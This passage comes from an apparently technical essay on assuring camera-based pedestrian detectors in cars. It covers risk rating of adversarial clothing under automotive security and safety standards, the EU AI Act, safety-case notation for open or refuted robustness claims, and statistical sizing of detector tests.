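| computes a pattern on a public detector | up to a month (4) | expert (6) | public (0) | 10 | high | 5 |
| computes one on the car maker's detector | up to a month (4) | expert (6) | confidential (7) | 17 | medium | 4 |
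| does the same but takes longer | up to six months (17) | expert (6) | confidential (7) | 30 | very low | 2 |

The value of 5 for high feasibility and the most severe impact matches the standard's scale as described in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025). The value of 4 is based on the assumption that values rise by one at each step between 2 and 5.

The top two rows apply only if a pattern made for another detector also works on the car's. If it does, they determine the result, because the standard's example rule takes the easiest path when several lead to the same threat. If it doesn't, the risk value depends heavily on how long the analyst expects the work to take, since the score rises from 4 points for a month to 17 for six months. Breier and Hou cite industry criticism that this method gives inconsistent results. They also mention a study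 Breier co-wrote on machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that no single value can express an attacker's effort.

They propose a stricter rule for attacks on vehicle hardware, which also makes sense for clothing. Analysts should rate the effort of a follower who repeats a known attack, unless evidence shows that each attacker has to start again. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, and in that time attack procedures become public. The first person to fool a car maker's detector might need six months and inside knowledge. Once that person posts the pattern online, everyone else belongs in the top row of the table. The pattern would probably work on every car that runs the same detector.

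Breier and Hou add that giving a hardware attack a very low rating amounts to claiming strong resistance, whether or not anybody has checked it. Likewise, an analyst who gives the shirt a low rating because "our detector is different" has made a robustness claim, and only computing patterns against that detector and testing them can support it. Moving Goal 4 to the security team doesn't remove the need for these tests, although it may put people in charge who are more used to thinking like an attacker.

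A high risk value does not oblige the manufacturer to fix the detector, because the manufacturer may choose to retain the risk. If that choice rests on an assumption, such as that hardly anybody wears these clothes, the manufacturer must record its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which it may then have to monitor. This is similar to an assumption in a GSN diagram, with the advantage that somebody can be assigned to check whether the assumption still holds. A newly published pattern would be an obvious reason to check again.

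### Adversarial examples in the EU AI Act

European law also treats adversarial examples as a security matter. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its robustness provisions cover errors, faults and inconsistencies. Its security provisions require resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model err. The European Commission's non-binding *Article 15* summary groups adversarial examples with data poisoning and confidentiality breaches. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the technical standards that will support them.

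Article 15 probably doesn't bind car makers directly. An emergency brake would count as a safety component even under the narrower definition in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), because it is meant to prevent injuries. But the Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside a product law only if Annex I lists that law in Section A. If the law is in Section B, the requirements enter through the product law itself.

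The Act has listed the type-approval regulations for cars in Section B since 2024. The 2026 amendments also moved machinery there, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes as a change to a "sectoral approach". The original Act also amended the type-approval regulations to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules on AI in vehicles. A rule on adversarial examples could therefore apply to cars only after the Commission writes it.

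Some in the industry expect high-risk obligations to apply to vehicle safety components. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from the European transport technology association ERTICO, gives 2 August 2028 as the start date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, that is the general date for Annex I, and ERTICO may have applied it to vehicles without distinguishing between the annex's two sections.

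### A wearer who isn't attacking the car

The safety and security standards both assume that engineers can recognise an attack. Adversarial clothing makes this difficult, because the wearer doesn't touch the vehicle and is the person most likely to get hurt. Suppose a woman wears a patterned coat to hide from surveillance cameras, and the pattern also hides her from a car's pedestrian detector. She has no interest in the car and may not know that its braking relies on a camera.

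This is hard to call foreseeable misuse, which ISO 21448 covers, because she isn't using the car. Nor is it feature abuse, which the standard excludes. The current definition requires a deliberate violation of the system's intended use. An earlier edition, since withdrawn (ISO, 2019), described feature abuse as "intentional alteration to the system operation", but the only system she means to affect is the surveillance camera. The standard also excludes cybersecurity threats, but nobody is threatening the car.

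The simplest reading is that the detector performs badly on something people wear, as SMIRK did with the road worker. That would be an ordinary performance insufficiency within the scope of ISO 21448, and a safety engineer would have to estimate how many people wear such coats. The estimate would be uncertain because fashions change, but safety engineers normally use estimates of this kind. This weakens the claim that computed patterns always need a different method.

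Now suppose a man wears the same coat to show his friends that the car can't see him. He is trying to make the detector fail, so this is a threat scenario for the security team. The camera image, the failure and the collision could be identical in both cases. Only the wearer's motive differs, and the car can't observe it and the engineers can't know it in advance.

A TARA may also handle the woman badly, because it compares the ways an attacker could reach a chosen result. Breier and Hou define one attack path as dominating another if it can cause at least as much damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. Anyone who wants a car to hit them can step out two metres in front of it in an ordinary coat. No security measure prevents this, and the car can't stop in time. An analyst could therefore conclude that the patterned coat adds nothing to the risk. This is correct for a person who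 wants a collision, but not for the woman, who would cross only where she expects the car to stop.

She might also drop out of the analysis earlier. Breier and Hou observe that an owner who attacks their own vehicle seems to be outside the scope of ISO/SAE 21434 unless others suffer. An analyst could easily make the mistake of applying the same reasoning to people who endanger only themselves by what they wear, even though she is a road user and the standard rates damage to road users. Each team could then cite its own standard for leaving her out, the security team because there is no attacker and the safety team because a computer designed the pattern to defeat detectors.

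Pavlitska and colleagues avoid this by carrying out both analyses on the same camera-based perception system. They include crafted inputs in both the TARA and the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the corresponding procedure in ISO 26262. Their TARA includes a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road. They rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to be physically close, and the resulting risk as high. They propose to reduce the risk by training the network on attacked images (adversarial training) and by making the system more robust to physical attacks.

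The HARA rates each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises (exposure) and whether the driver can still prevent harm (controllability). Pavlitska and colleagues give crafted inputs the worst controllability rating, since highly automated cars have no driver who could take over. But the exposure rating requires the estimate that security engineers consider impossible. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge basing their risk levels on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. Their approach ensures that someone considers the woman in the coat, but the estimate of how often a car will meet her is a guess.

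## The view that the safety case must carry adversarial robustness as an open claim

Engineers who keep adversarial robustness in the safety case argue that if a printed pattern makes a detector overlook a person, the detector has learned to rely on image features that have little to do with whether a person is there. On this view, the weakness exists whether or not anybody ever wears such a pattern, so the safety case has to state it even if the manufacturer has no evidence of having solved it.

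### A weakness of the trained network

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, made an early version of this argument for a self-driving car's camera-based object detector. Their top goal is that the remaining risk from the detector's insufficiencies is acceptable, and they support it with five sub-goals, one for each cause of insufficiency they identified. They discuss adversarial examples under the sub-goal that the detector behaves uniformly over critical classes of situations. These are images that look almost unchanged to a person but receive a completely different and confident answer from the network. They consider it unclear whether such images occur naturally or whether anyone would exploit them, but think they matter because they show that a network can give weight to the wrong features. They ask for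 an argument that the probability of such errors has been minimised, especially in critical situations, which is a much weaker requirement than a detector that nobody can fool.

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, call the problem "robustness deficits of the trained function". To look for questionable features in an actual pedestrian detector, they trained a small network on CityPersons, a set of street photographs, and searched for internal channels that respond to the lower half of a person's body. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian. On 383 test images from Munich, the ten channels they list were active in 80% to 85% of cases with the legs visible and in 5% to 25% with the legs masked. They conclude that the network is sensitive to particular body parts, and that counting false positives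 and false negatives would not have revealed this.

The experiment is less alarming than it may sound, because a channel selected for responding to legs will respond less when the legs are masked, and Burton and colleagues don't report how many masked pedestrians the detector then missed. The result does help explain how patterned trousers might fool the detector, although the experiment did not include any.

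A shirt with a conspicuous print is not an "almost unchanged" image, so these definitions don't quite fit adversarial clothing. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), engineers at Bosch, come closer in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*. They list nine safety concerns about neural networks in vehicles, one of which is brittleness. Under brittleness they group noise, weather, rotated objects and adversarial examples, and they single out patches as especially relevant to driving. Someone with a patch only has to change the scene in front of the camera, whereas altering the raw camera data requires breaking into the vehicle, so patches are much easier to use on many cars.

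*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), a later Bosch revision that expands the list to fourteen concerns, traces a patch through the cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448. In its example, a car should stop at a stop sign. The patch is the triggering condition, and the network's brittleness is the source of the insufficiency that the patch triggers. The missed sign is the output insufficiency, and driving on is the hazardous behaviour. Fog would fit the same model. Abrecht and colleagues add that different triggers can cause the same wrong output and need different remedies. This is a good reason to give fog and printed patterns separate goals, since solving one may do nothing about the other.

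The example is hard to fit within the scope of ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise treat outside factors that intentionally exploit a vulnerability, such as manipulated inputs, as security rather than safety concerns. That position is compatible with keeping adversarial robustness in the safety case if one separates the weakness from the person who exploits it. The security team can analyse who might attack and how, but the network's brittleness is already in the car when it leaves the factory, and the woman in the patterned coat would trigger it without attacking anybody.

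### How published safety arguments treat attacks

Enough safety arguments for vehicle cameras are public to check how often this claim is left open. Some are templates for others to fill in. Schwalbe and colleagues (2020), in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, illustrate their template with pedestrian detection, and Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components*, apply theirs to a system that avoids pedestrians. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, in *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification*, deal with traffic signs. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, use a theorem prover to test the logic of a small argument about pedestrians. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance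 for machine learning*, works through a pedestrian detector's errors, their causes and the available countermeasures. The most recent is Feifel's (2025) doctoral dissertation on camera-based pedestrian detection.

| Authors | System | Treatment of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017 | Object detector | Discuss them under a sub-goal, without evidence |
| Burton and colleagues, 2019 | Pedestrian detector | Name the weakness and assess a verification method on paper |
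| Gauerhof and colleagues, 2020 | Pedestrian detector at crossings | Record that nobody had tested for them |
| Schwalbe and colleagues, 2020 | Pedestrian detector | Name "instability" as a weakness and cite research on attacks |
| Wozniak and colleagues, 2020 | Pedestrian avoidance | Leave them out of the abstract |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2021 | Pedestrian detector | Do not address them |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 2021 | Traffic sign classifier | Leave them out of the abstract |
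| Borg and colleagues, 2022 | SMIRK | Exclude them from the scope |
| Burton, 2022 | Pedestrian detector | Names the weakness and proposes measures, without results |
| Feifel, 2025 | Pedestrian detector | Starts from changes in the car's environment |

None of these arguments, as published or summarised, includes the result of an attack on the detector, so it is fair to say that adversarial robustness usually goes untested. It is less clear whether authors usually acknowledge this. Five of the ten mention the weakness without evidence that it has been solved, Borg and colleagues exclude it, and three appear not to raise it. In the remaining one, Feifel's changes in the environment may or may not include a patterned shirt. Five is a minimum, since authors may discuss attacks in the body of a text and leave them out of the abstract.

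Burton or Gauerhof is an author of at least four of the five in which the weakness is acknowledged. The lists of safety concerns by Willers and colleagues and by Abrecht and colleagues also come from Bosch, where Burton and Gauerhof were working in 2019. Acknowledging the gap may therefore be a habit of one circle of engineers more than of the whole field. That circle's influence may have spread, though, since Abrecht and colleagues report that the idea of safety concerns has already inspired standards work, including ISO/PAS 8800.

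All ten are research publications. A manufacturer's safety case may be more thorough because the manufacturer can attack the real detector, or it may be less candid because lawyers will read it.

### No failure rate for a chosen input

Several reasons explain why authors leave the claim open, and they are not equally strong. One is that attackers choose their patterns, so testers can't estimate a failure rate by sampling. Burton's definition of an acceptably safe system helps to locate the difficulty. In simplified form it is

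P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

A is the set of assumptions about the input, such as daytime and a pedestrian within 50 metres. G is the guarantee, for example that the detector finds the pedestrian, and AC is the acceptance criterion, for example 93%. To calculate the left-hand side, an engineer needs the probability of every input that can occur in the ODD. Burton points out that nobody can know these probabilities exactly for a real road, even without attackers. Engineers can approximate them for rain but, as supporters of the security view point out, hardly at all for patterned clothing.

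The formula is also a poor guide to attacks because a detector can meet the criterion while missing everyone who wears a certain pattern. Suppose it misses all of these wearers and 3% of other pedestrians. If one pedestrian in a million wears the pattern, the overall miss rate is 3.0001%. The rate reaches a limit of 7% only when about one pedestrian in 24 wears it.

Testers can measure the miss rate among people who wear one particular pattern, as Zhang and colleagues did for their shirt and trousers. A manufacturer could print every published pattern, film people wearing them and claim a maximum miss rate for that collection. This claim would be bounded, like one about rain, and would cover people who copy a pattern from the internet, but not new patterns that somebody computes later. The lack of an overall failure rate therefore rules out a statistical claim about all patterns, but not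 one about a specific list.

### Failed attacks and missing limits

If a developer attacks its own detector and fails, it has learned little about whether somebody else would succeed. Burton and colleagues express the aim of such testing as a search for a counterexample:

there is an input i for which A(i) holds and G(i, M(i)) does not

Finding an adversarial input shows that the detector can be fooled, but an attack that finds none leaves the question undecided. The attack may have failed because the detector is strong, because the search was weak, or because it had too little computing time. No finite test covers all possible rain either, but rain images can be a representative sample.

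The record of defences supports this caution. Willers and colleagues list three kinds that seemed to work until other researchers broke them soon after publication: distillation (training a second network on the outputs of the first), transforming the image, for instance by JPEG compression, and hiding the gradients that attackers use to compute a pattern. In 2020 they saw only two approaches that were effective to some degree and had some acceptance among researchers. One of these, adversarial training, does not guarantee that the developer has trained against the strongest possible attack. The 2025 experiment in which a single set of clothes broke several defences suggests that the problem remains.

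A mathematical proof would avoid the uncertainty left when a search finds no adversarial example. Burton and colleagues assess a method that searches a region around an image exhaustively, so it can establish that the region contains no misclassification. They find it sound but hard to use in a safety case. The result applies only to the images and region size that the analyst chose, its relation to the detector's performance on the road is unclear, and they know of no good way to extend it to the entire input domain. A patterned shirt changes a large part of a person's appearance, so the resulting image probably lies far outside any region small enough for such a search. The same applies to the robustness certificates that Burton suggests in 2022 to reduce missed pedestrians, because he proposes them for minor changes to the input.

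Another reason for leaving the claim open is that there is no agreement on how large a pattern may be or where on the body it may sit. Willers and colleagues write that developers can't assume any threat model by default. A standard might one day set one for vehicles, but until then each developer has to choose and justify its own.

This is a weaker reason than the others, since developers also choose their own limits for fog. A developer could claim robustness to patterns of up to 20 by 20 centimetres on the chest and test that, but attackers can exceed the limit without the car detecting it. A more natural limit comes from the principle Hu and colleagues apply to corruptions, that a system should recognise what people still recognise. The detector would then have to find anybody whom an attentive driver would recognise as a person. This limit is easy to defend but extremely hard to meet.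 Somebody dressed as a dustbin would fall outside the claim, but a person in a full suit of printed camouflage would usually fall inside it.

An agreed threat model would not settle how many misses are acceptable. Willers and colleagues leave open when a developer has sufficiently mitigated a safety concern, because often nobody can derive the threshold analytically. This affects their other concerns too, but for rain a developer can at least start from an acceptable number of accidents per kilometre. For adversarial patterns, the developer would again need to know what share of pedestrians wear them.

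### Unproven and refuted claims

The remaining reason is that published attacks already succeed. This is evidence against the claim, whereas the other reasons explain why there is no evidence for it.

Goal 4 in the example diagram covers every pattern made to hide a pedestrian, so one pattern that clearly pushes the detector over its permitted miss rate refutes it. Zhang and colleagues found such a pattern for an undefended Faster R-CNN. Two wearers are a small sample, but a 96% failure rate is so far above the 7% limit that testing more would hardly change the conclusion. If a manufacturer put that detector into a car, Goal 4 would be false, and marking the goal as undeveloped would mislead readers.

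For a detector that nobody has attacked, Goal 4 is unproven and probably false. Published results on networks of the same general kind make it likely that some pattern works on this detector too, but those networks had different training images and perhaps no defences. The manufacturer can test this by computing patterns on its own detector and filming people who wear them. If a pattern works, the status of the goal changes from open to refuted.

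This gives manufacturers a reason not to attack their own detectors. A manufacturer whose attack succeeds must report a refuted claim, while one that never tries can keep the milder diamond. The diamond doesn't distinguish a manufacturer that has run no attacks from one that has spent a year attacking its detector without success. An assessor should therefore ask what attacks the manufacturer has run and with how much effort, and should not treat "none" as a neutral answer.

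Refuting the unrestricted claim does not refute narrower ones. The detector might still find people who carry a small patch, or people wearing any published pattern except two. Burton and colleagues' contracts, which pair assumptions about the input with guarantees about the output, suit this narrowing because the safety case author can tighten the assumptions until the evidence supports the guarantee. The author should then keep the refuted claim visible, or readers may assume nobody had considered it.

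### Recording counter-evidence in GSN

Spriggs (2012), in *Counter-Evidence*, a chapter of a textbook on GSN, treats evidence that refutes an argument as a "potentially worse situation" and suggests ways to cope with it. Safety case writers now also have symbols for such evidence. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists "dialectic", recording arguments against a claim, as a category of change.

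*Dialectic Extension*, a manual page for software that draws GSN diagrams from text files, describes two new elements, the counter goal and the counter solution. An author can use either to challenge another element of the diagram, and marks that element as defeated if the challenge succeeds. For the Faster R-CNN detector, the relevant part of the diagram might look like this.

- Goal 4 (defeated): The detector finds pedestrians as required when they wear or carry patterns made to hide them.
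  - Counter goal, challenging Goal 4: The detector misses people in a certain printed shirt and trousers in more than 7% of images.
    - Counter solution: the report on Zhang and colleagues' filmed test.

An author can also mark only the link between two elements as defeated. Suppose the developer had supported Goal 4 with tests on people wearing random patterns, and a critic objected, as before, that these tests don't predict the effect of computed patterns. The author would then mark the link from the tests to Goal 4 as defeated. The test results would still be correct, and the developer could use them to support a claim about unusual clothing.

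The masked-legs experiment would fit in the same way. Burton and colleagues present it as counter-evidence to confidence in the test data, because a test set with some partly hidden pedestrians might not reveal that a detector relies on legs. In a diagram, it would challenge the link between the test results and the claim about hidden pedestrians.

The extension lets the safety case's authors record a defeat, but they still decide whether a challenge has succeeded, and they may leave one unresolved for years. The assessor's judgement matters more than the symbol. Still, an assessor can see from a counter goal that an attack worked, which the hollow diamond doesn't show.

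### What the top goal is worth

An author who leaves Goal 4 open, or marks it as defeated, must still decide what to claim at the top of the diagram. A small argument by Cheng and colleagues is a useful warning. They wanted to show that a detector's boxes always cover the whole pedestrian if software enlarges every box to 1.9 times its width and 1.2 times its height. They supported this with two claims, that the enlargement was sufficient on the training images and that those images faithfully represented the ODD.

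They then translated the argument into formal logic and checked it with a theorem prover. The top goal did not follow, even with an unrealistically strong claim about the training images. They had forgotten to claim that the annotators' boxes enclose the actual pedestrians, and they had to add the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. Some published methods calculate confidence in a top goal from confidence in the claims beneath it. With full confidence in both original claims, such a method could give 100% confidence in a goal that had not been established. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these figures are only upper bounds.

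In the pedestrian example, suppose assessors are 99% confident in Goal 2, on clear conditions, and 99% confident in Goal 3, on corruptions. If the two judgements are independent, a method that ignores Goal 4 would put confidence in Goal 1 at about 98%. But if Goal 1 can't be true without Goal 4, confidence in Goal 1 can't exceed confidence in Goal 4. Nobody has a confidence figure for an open claim, and confidence in a refuted claim is close to zero.

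Whether Goal 1 needs Goal 4 depends on what "as required" means. SMIRK's requirements cover pedestrians regardless of appearance. If a developer applies the miss limit to each kind of appearance, one successful pattern makes Goal 1 false. If the limit applies only to the average over all pedestrians, Goal 1 can be true while Goal 4 is false, as long as few people wear the pattern. The developer should then redraw the diagram to show that Goal 1 depends on a claim that wearers are rare, not on the detector finding them.

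Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann's top goal lets the safety case leave adversarial robustness open, since they claim only that the remaining risk is acceptable. An author can admit that the detector fails on some patterns and still argue that the risk is acceptable, by estimating how many people will wear them and what happens when the car meets someone who does. Security engineers distrust this estimate, so it needs checking after the car is on sale. Abrecht and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field, to check their estimates of the remaining risk and identify new risks. A manufacturer that relies on adversarial clothing being rare could add it to that monitoring and reopen the claim if shops start selling it.

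## How many tests a bounded claim needs

How many pedestrians a developer has to film to support a claim about fog depends on the exact wording of the claim. A bounded claim might read:

> In daytime fog with 100 to 150 metres of visibility, the detector misses at most 7% of upright pedestrians within 50 metres, with 95% confidence.

Borg and colleagues state SMIRK's 7% limit without a confidence level, so a measured rate of 6.9% would satisfy it whether it came from a thousand images or a million. Each phrase in the longer version of the claim narrows it.

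| Phrase | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| In fog with 100 to 150 metres of visibility | Thicker and thinner fog, rain, snow, dirt on the lens |
| By day | Night, dusk, headlights shining into the fog |
| The detector | The radar, the brakes, any later version of the network |
| Misses at most 7% | False alarms, and which people the detector misses |
| Upright pedestrians | People who are sitting, lying or crouching, and wheelchair users |
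| Within 50 metres | People whom a faster car would have to detect earlier |
| With 95% confidence | Certainty |

The last phrase means that if the true miss rate were above 7%, a test of this kind would wrongly support the claim at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. That chance also depends on how good we expected the detector to be before the test.

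The wording still needs the confidence and overlap thresholds that define a miss. It also needs a companion claim about false alarms, because otherwise a developer could lower the confidence threshold until the detector passed. The main claim must also state what the 7% is a percentage of. In the calculations below, it is a percentage of encounters, where an encounter is one approach by the car to one pedestrian. At first, the tester takes a single image from each encounter.

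### From misses to a limit

All the test results in this and the following calculations are invented. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 independent encounters in the right kind of fog and the detector misses 50 people. The measured miss rate is 5%, but another 1,000 encounters would give a slightly different figure, so the tester needs an upper limit for the true rate. The exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper-Pearson limit, is the miss rate p at which 50 or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time. For k misses in n encounters, it is the solution of

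Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j encounters out of n. For 50 misses in 1,000 the limit is about 6.3%, so the claim holds. For 60 misses it is about 7.4%, and the claim fails even though the measured rate is only 6%. The largest number of misses that still passes is 56.

The method is cautious, because, as *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) points out, the actual chance that a Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true value is never below the stated confidence level. A failed test doesn't refute the claim. With 60 misses the true rate may well be below 7%, and a larger test might show it. But the tester has to fix the number of encounters beforehand. A tester who fails with 1,000 encounters, adds another 1,000 and tests again has had two chances to pass a bad detector, so the real risk of passing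 one is above 5%.

If the detector misses nobody, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. A 7% limit on the miss rate then requires 42 encounters, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. With one miss, the 7% limit requires 66.

Such small tests are a gamble for the developer. A detector with a true miss rate of 3.5%, half the permitted rate, would get through 42 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a standard formula for planning a test that a good detector will probably pass:

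n ≥ (z₁ √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the permitted miss rate and p is the rate the developer expects. The value z₁ sets the risk of failing a good detector and z₂ the risk of passing a bad one. (Wiesbrock calls the first risk α and the second β. Safety tests usually do the opposite, so a reader who copies the formula should check which of them is the 5%.) For a 7% limit, a 5% risk of passing a bad detector and a 10% risk of failing a good one, the results are:

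| Expected miss rate | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | about 350 |
| 5% | about 1,200 |
| 6% | about 5,200 |

A detector that barely meets its requirement needs many more tests than one with a wide margin. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) calculates the chance of a successful test in advance. It combines a limit on perception failures with a limit on how often the car meets obstacles, and notes that more confidence in one can make up for less confidence in the other.

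These numbers are manageable because 7% is a lenient limit. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, do the same zero-failure calculation for fatal accidents. They start from German traffic in 2019, with roughly one death per 250 million kilometres, and assume that the public would expect a self-driving car to be 10 to 100 times safer. Even with no fatal accident, the test would need between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion labelled images. The cheapest version would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Many of their factors are openly ad hoc, but even large changes to them would not make it feasible to show, by directly testing the camera software, that a whole vehicle is safer than a human driver.

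### Frames from the same encounter

If a detector misses a woman in a grey coat in one camera frame, it will probably miss her in the next one too. The 1,000 images that a camera produces in about half a minute, at 30 images a second, are therefore not 1,000 independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give other reasons why failures cluster. A car can drive into conditions that keep getting harder, or a first failure can leave the software in a corrupted state that makes the next one more likely.

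Suppose the 1,000 images come from only 100 encounters, with 10 frames each, and the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter is 0.5. With a miss rate of 5%, this means that if the detector misses somebody in one frame, it misses the same person in any other frame of that encounter about 52% of the time. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the formula

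effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation. Here that gives 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182 independent images. Fifty misses in 1,000 become about 9 in 182, and the upper limit rises from 6.3% to about 8.5%. The claim now fails, although the detector and the count of misses are the same.

Extracting more frames from the same videos hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.5 between frames, 100 encounters provide no more information than 200 independent images, however many frames each contains. To support the 7% claim at the same measured rate, the developer would need about 260 encounters of 10 frames.

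The tester has to estimate the correlation between frames from the data, for example from how often misses occur together. Gottschalk and colleagues instead use a rule of thumb, assuming that frames are strongly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre and hardly correlated after 10 metres. That may be reasonable for the general safety of a stretch of road, but a pedestrian is wearing the same coat 10 metres later, so misses caused by the coat can still be correlated. For a pedestrian claim it is safer to treat the whole encounter as one test, and to count it as failed if the detector breaks a rule that matters for braking, such as no more than one miss in five frames. Encounters can be correlated as well. A hundred people filmed on one foggy morning on one street are weaker evidence about fog than a hundred people filmed on twenty foggy mornings.

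SMIRK's final test used 208,884 images but far fewer independent tests. The images come from scripted runs in which the car stands still while a figure walks or runs in a straight line, and the simulator saves ten images a second. Three figures each go through the same 616 scenarios, which gives 1,848 runs of roughly 113 images each. The sample is smaller still for the requirement that SMIRK detect people regardless of their appearance, because the test included only three appearances. SMIRK missed its limit for one of them, the road worker. Even if it had met the limit for all three, the upper bound on the share of appearances for which it fails would be 63%.

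Instead of correcting the sample size, Salako and Zhao ask how much confidence an assessor can justify if the tests might be correlated, and take the most pessimistic answer compatible with what the assessor knew beforehand. They find that in some scenarios a test with no failures gives less confidence than a test with a few. This is probably because a long run of successes can also mean that the tests were all alike, while isolated failures suggest that they varied. They also find that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in a system, even favourable results eventually lower it. A developer should therefore bring other evidence, for instance on how it trained the detector, before the final test begins.

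The same issue affects methods that turn test results into confidence scores for a safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) converts 2,334 detections and 106 misses by a cone detector into a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The uncertainty is so small because the formula divides 2 by the number of results plus 2. If each cone had appeared in ten images, counting each cone once would raise the uncertainty about tenfold. The method also adds uncertainty to allow for doubts about the dataset, but someone has to choose the amount.

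### Testing many conditions

Detector tests usually cover more than one condition. A common set of simulated corruptions has 15 types at five severities, so a developer could make a separate claim for each of 75 conditions. Suppose each claim is that the miss rate is at most 7%, but the true rate is slightly above 7% in every condition. At 95% confidence, each false claim still has up to a 5% chance of passing, so three or four will typically pass. If the developer puts only those in the safety case, all the claims it reports from these tests will be false.

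The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of claims. Each of the 75 claims then needs 99.93% confidence. With no misses, the developer needs 101 encounters per condition instead of 42. With 1,000 encounters per condition, the detector may miss at most 45 people instead of 56. The fog result, with 50 misses, passed when fog was the only test but now fails.

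The correction isn't needed if the developer claims that the detector meets the limit in all 75 conditions and withdraws the whole claim if a single one fails. In that case 95% confidence for each condition is enough, because a detector that exceeds the limit in any condition has at most a 5% chance of passing the test there. But the combined claim is hard to establish. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% in every condition passes a test of 1,000 encounters about 83% of the time, so if the 75 tests are independent, its chance of passing all of them is around one in a million. The developer needs a much better detector, far more data or fewer conditions.

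Averaging over the conditions leaves only one number to test, but a low average can hide conditions with high miss rates. Suppose a detector misses 4% of pedestrians in 70 conditions and 40% in the other five. The average is 6.4%, and with 200 encounters per condition the upper limit is about 6.7%. These results support the claim that the average is below 7%, but not the claim that the miss rate is below 7% in each condition, which is false. Testing more would only make the average more precise.

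In an example from Wiesbrock, a system must miss a person on a railway track in at most 1 of 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin in 1 of 10 billion cases and people with dark skin in 2 of 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million, the permitted rate, but the system misses people with dark skin at twice that rate. Wiesbrock proposes testing each group separately against the same limit, with the other conditions in their normal proportions for that group. Burton likewise suggests that safety requirements can limit how unevenly errors fall across classes of input, and how many may occur in a row.

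### What goes into the sample

The binomial limit applies only to the population from which the encounters were sampled. In the fog example, suppose the detector misses 15% of people 40 to 50 metres away and 3% of those closer. If a fifth of the test encounters are in the far group, the overall miss rate is 5.4%. If half are, it is 9%. Two careful testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same detector.

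Wiesbrock therefore wants developers to write down how often each situation occurs in the ODD and then draw test cases in those proportions. This rules out using combinatorial tests as statistical evidence. SMIRK's 25 braking scenarios, chosen so that every pair of settings occurred, may be good at finding faults, but the share SMIRK passes doesn't estimate how it would perform on a real road. If the test data already exist, the developer can reweight the results to match the proportions in the ODD, but must then recalculate the confidence levels. The proportions are the method's weak point, because many of them are hard to find. Weather records can provide the share of foggy hours, but hardly anybody will know how many pedestrians cross the road in fog at a distance of 45 metres. Based on experiments with a simple example, Wiesbrock argues that even a rough model of the proportions is better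 than none.

Labelling errors also affect the result. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) work through an example with a stop-sign detector that may miss at most 0.2% of signs, with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 images, it passes if it misses fewer than 149. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which each wrong label hides a miss, and the detector must then miss fewer than 64 to pass. Labelling errors matter more in fog, where annotators can overlook the same people as the detector. If annotators leave out 1% of the pedestrians in the invented test, the limit of 6.3% becomes about 7.3%, and the claim fails.

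Kläs and colleagues also account for use outside the stated conditions. Nobody can test everything outside them, so they count all such use as failure. If the car operates there 0.05% of the time, the permitted miss rate in the test falls from 0.2% to 0.15%. A developer can take credit for on-board checks that catch some of the detector's misses, provided it has measured how many they catch. Few published safety arguments combine these factors in a single calculation, and a developer could easily adopt the approach. Kläs and colleagues treat the 100,000 images as independent, although they list correlated data as a threat to such a result.

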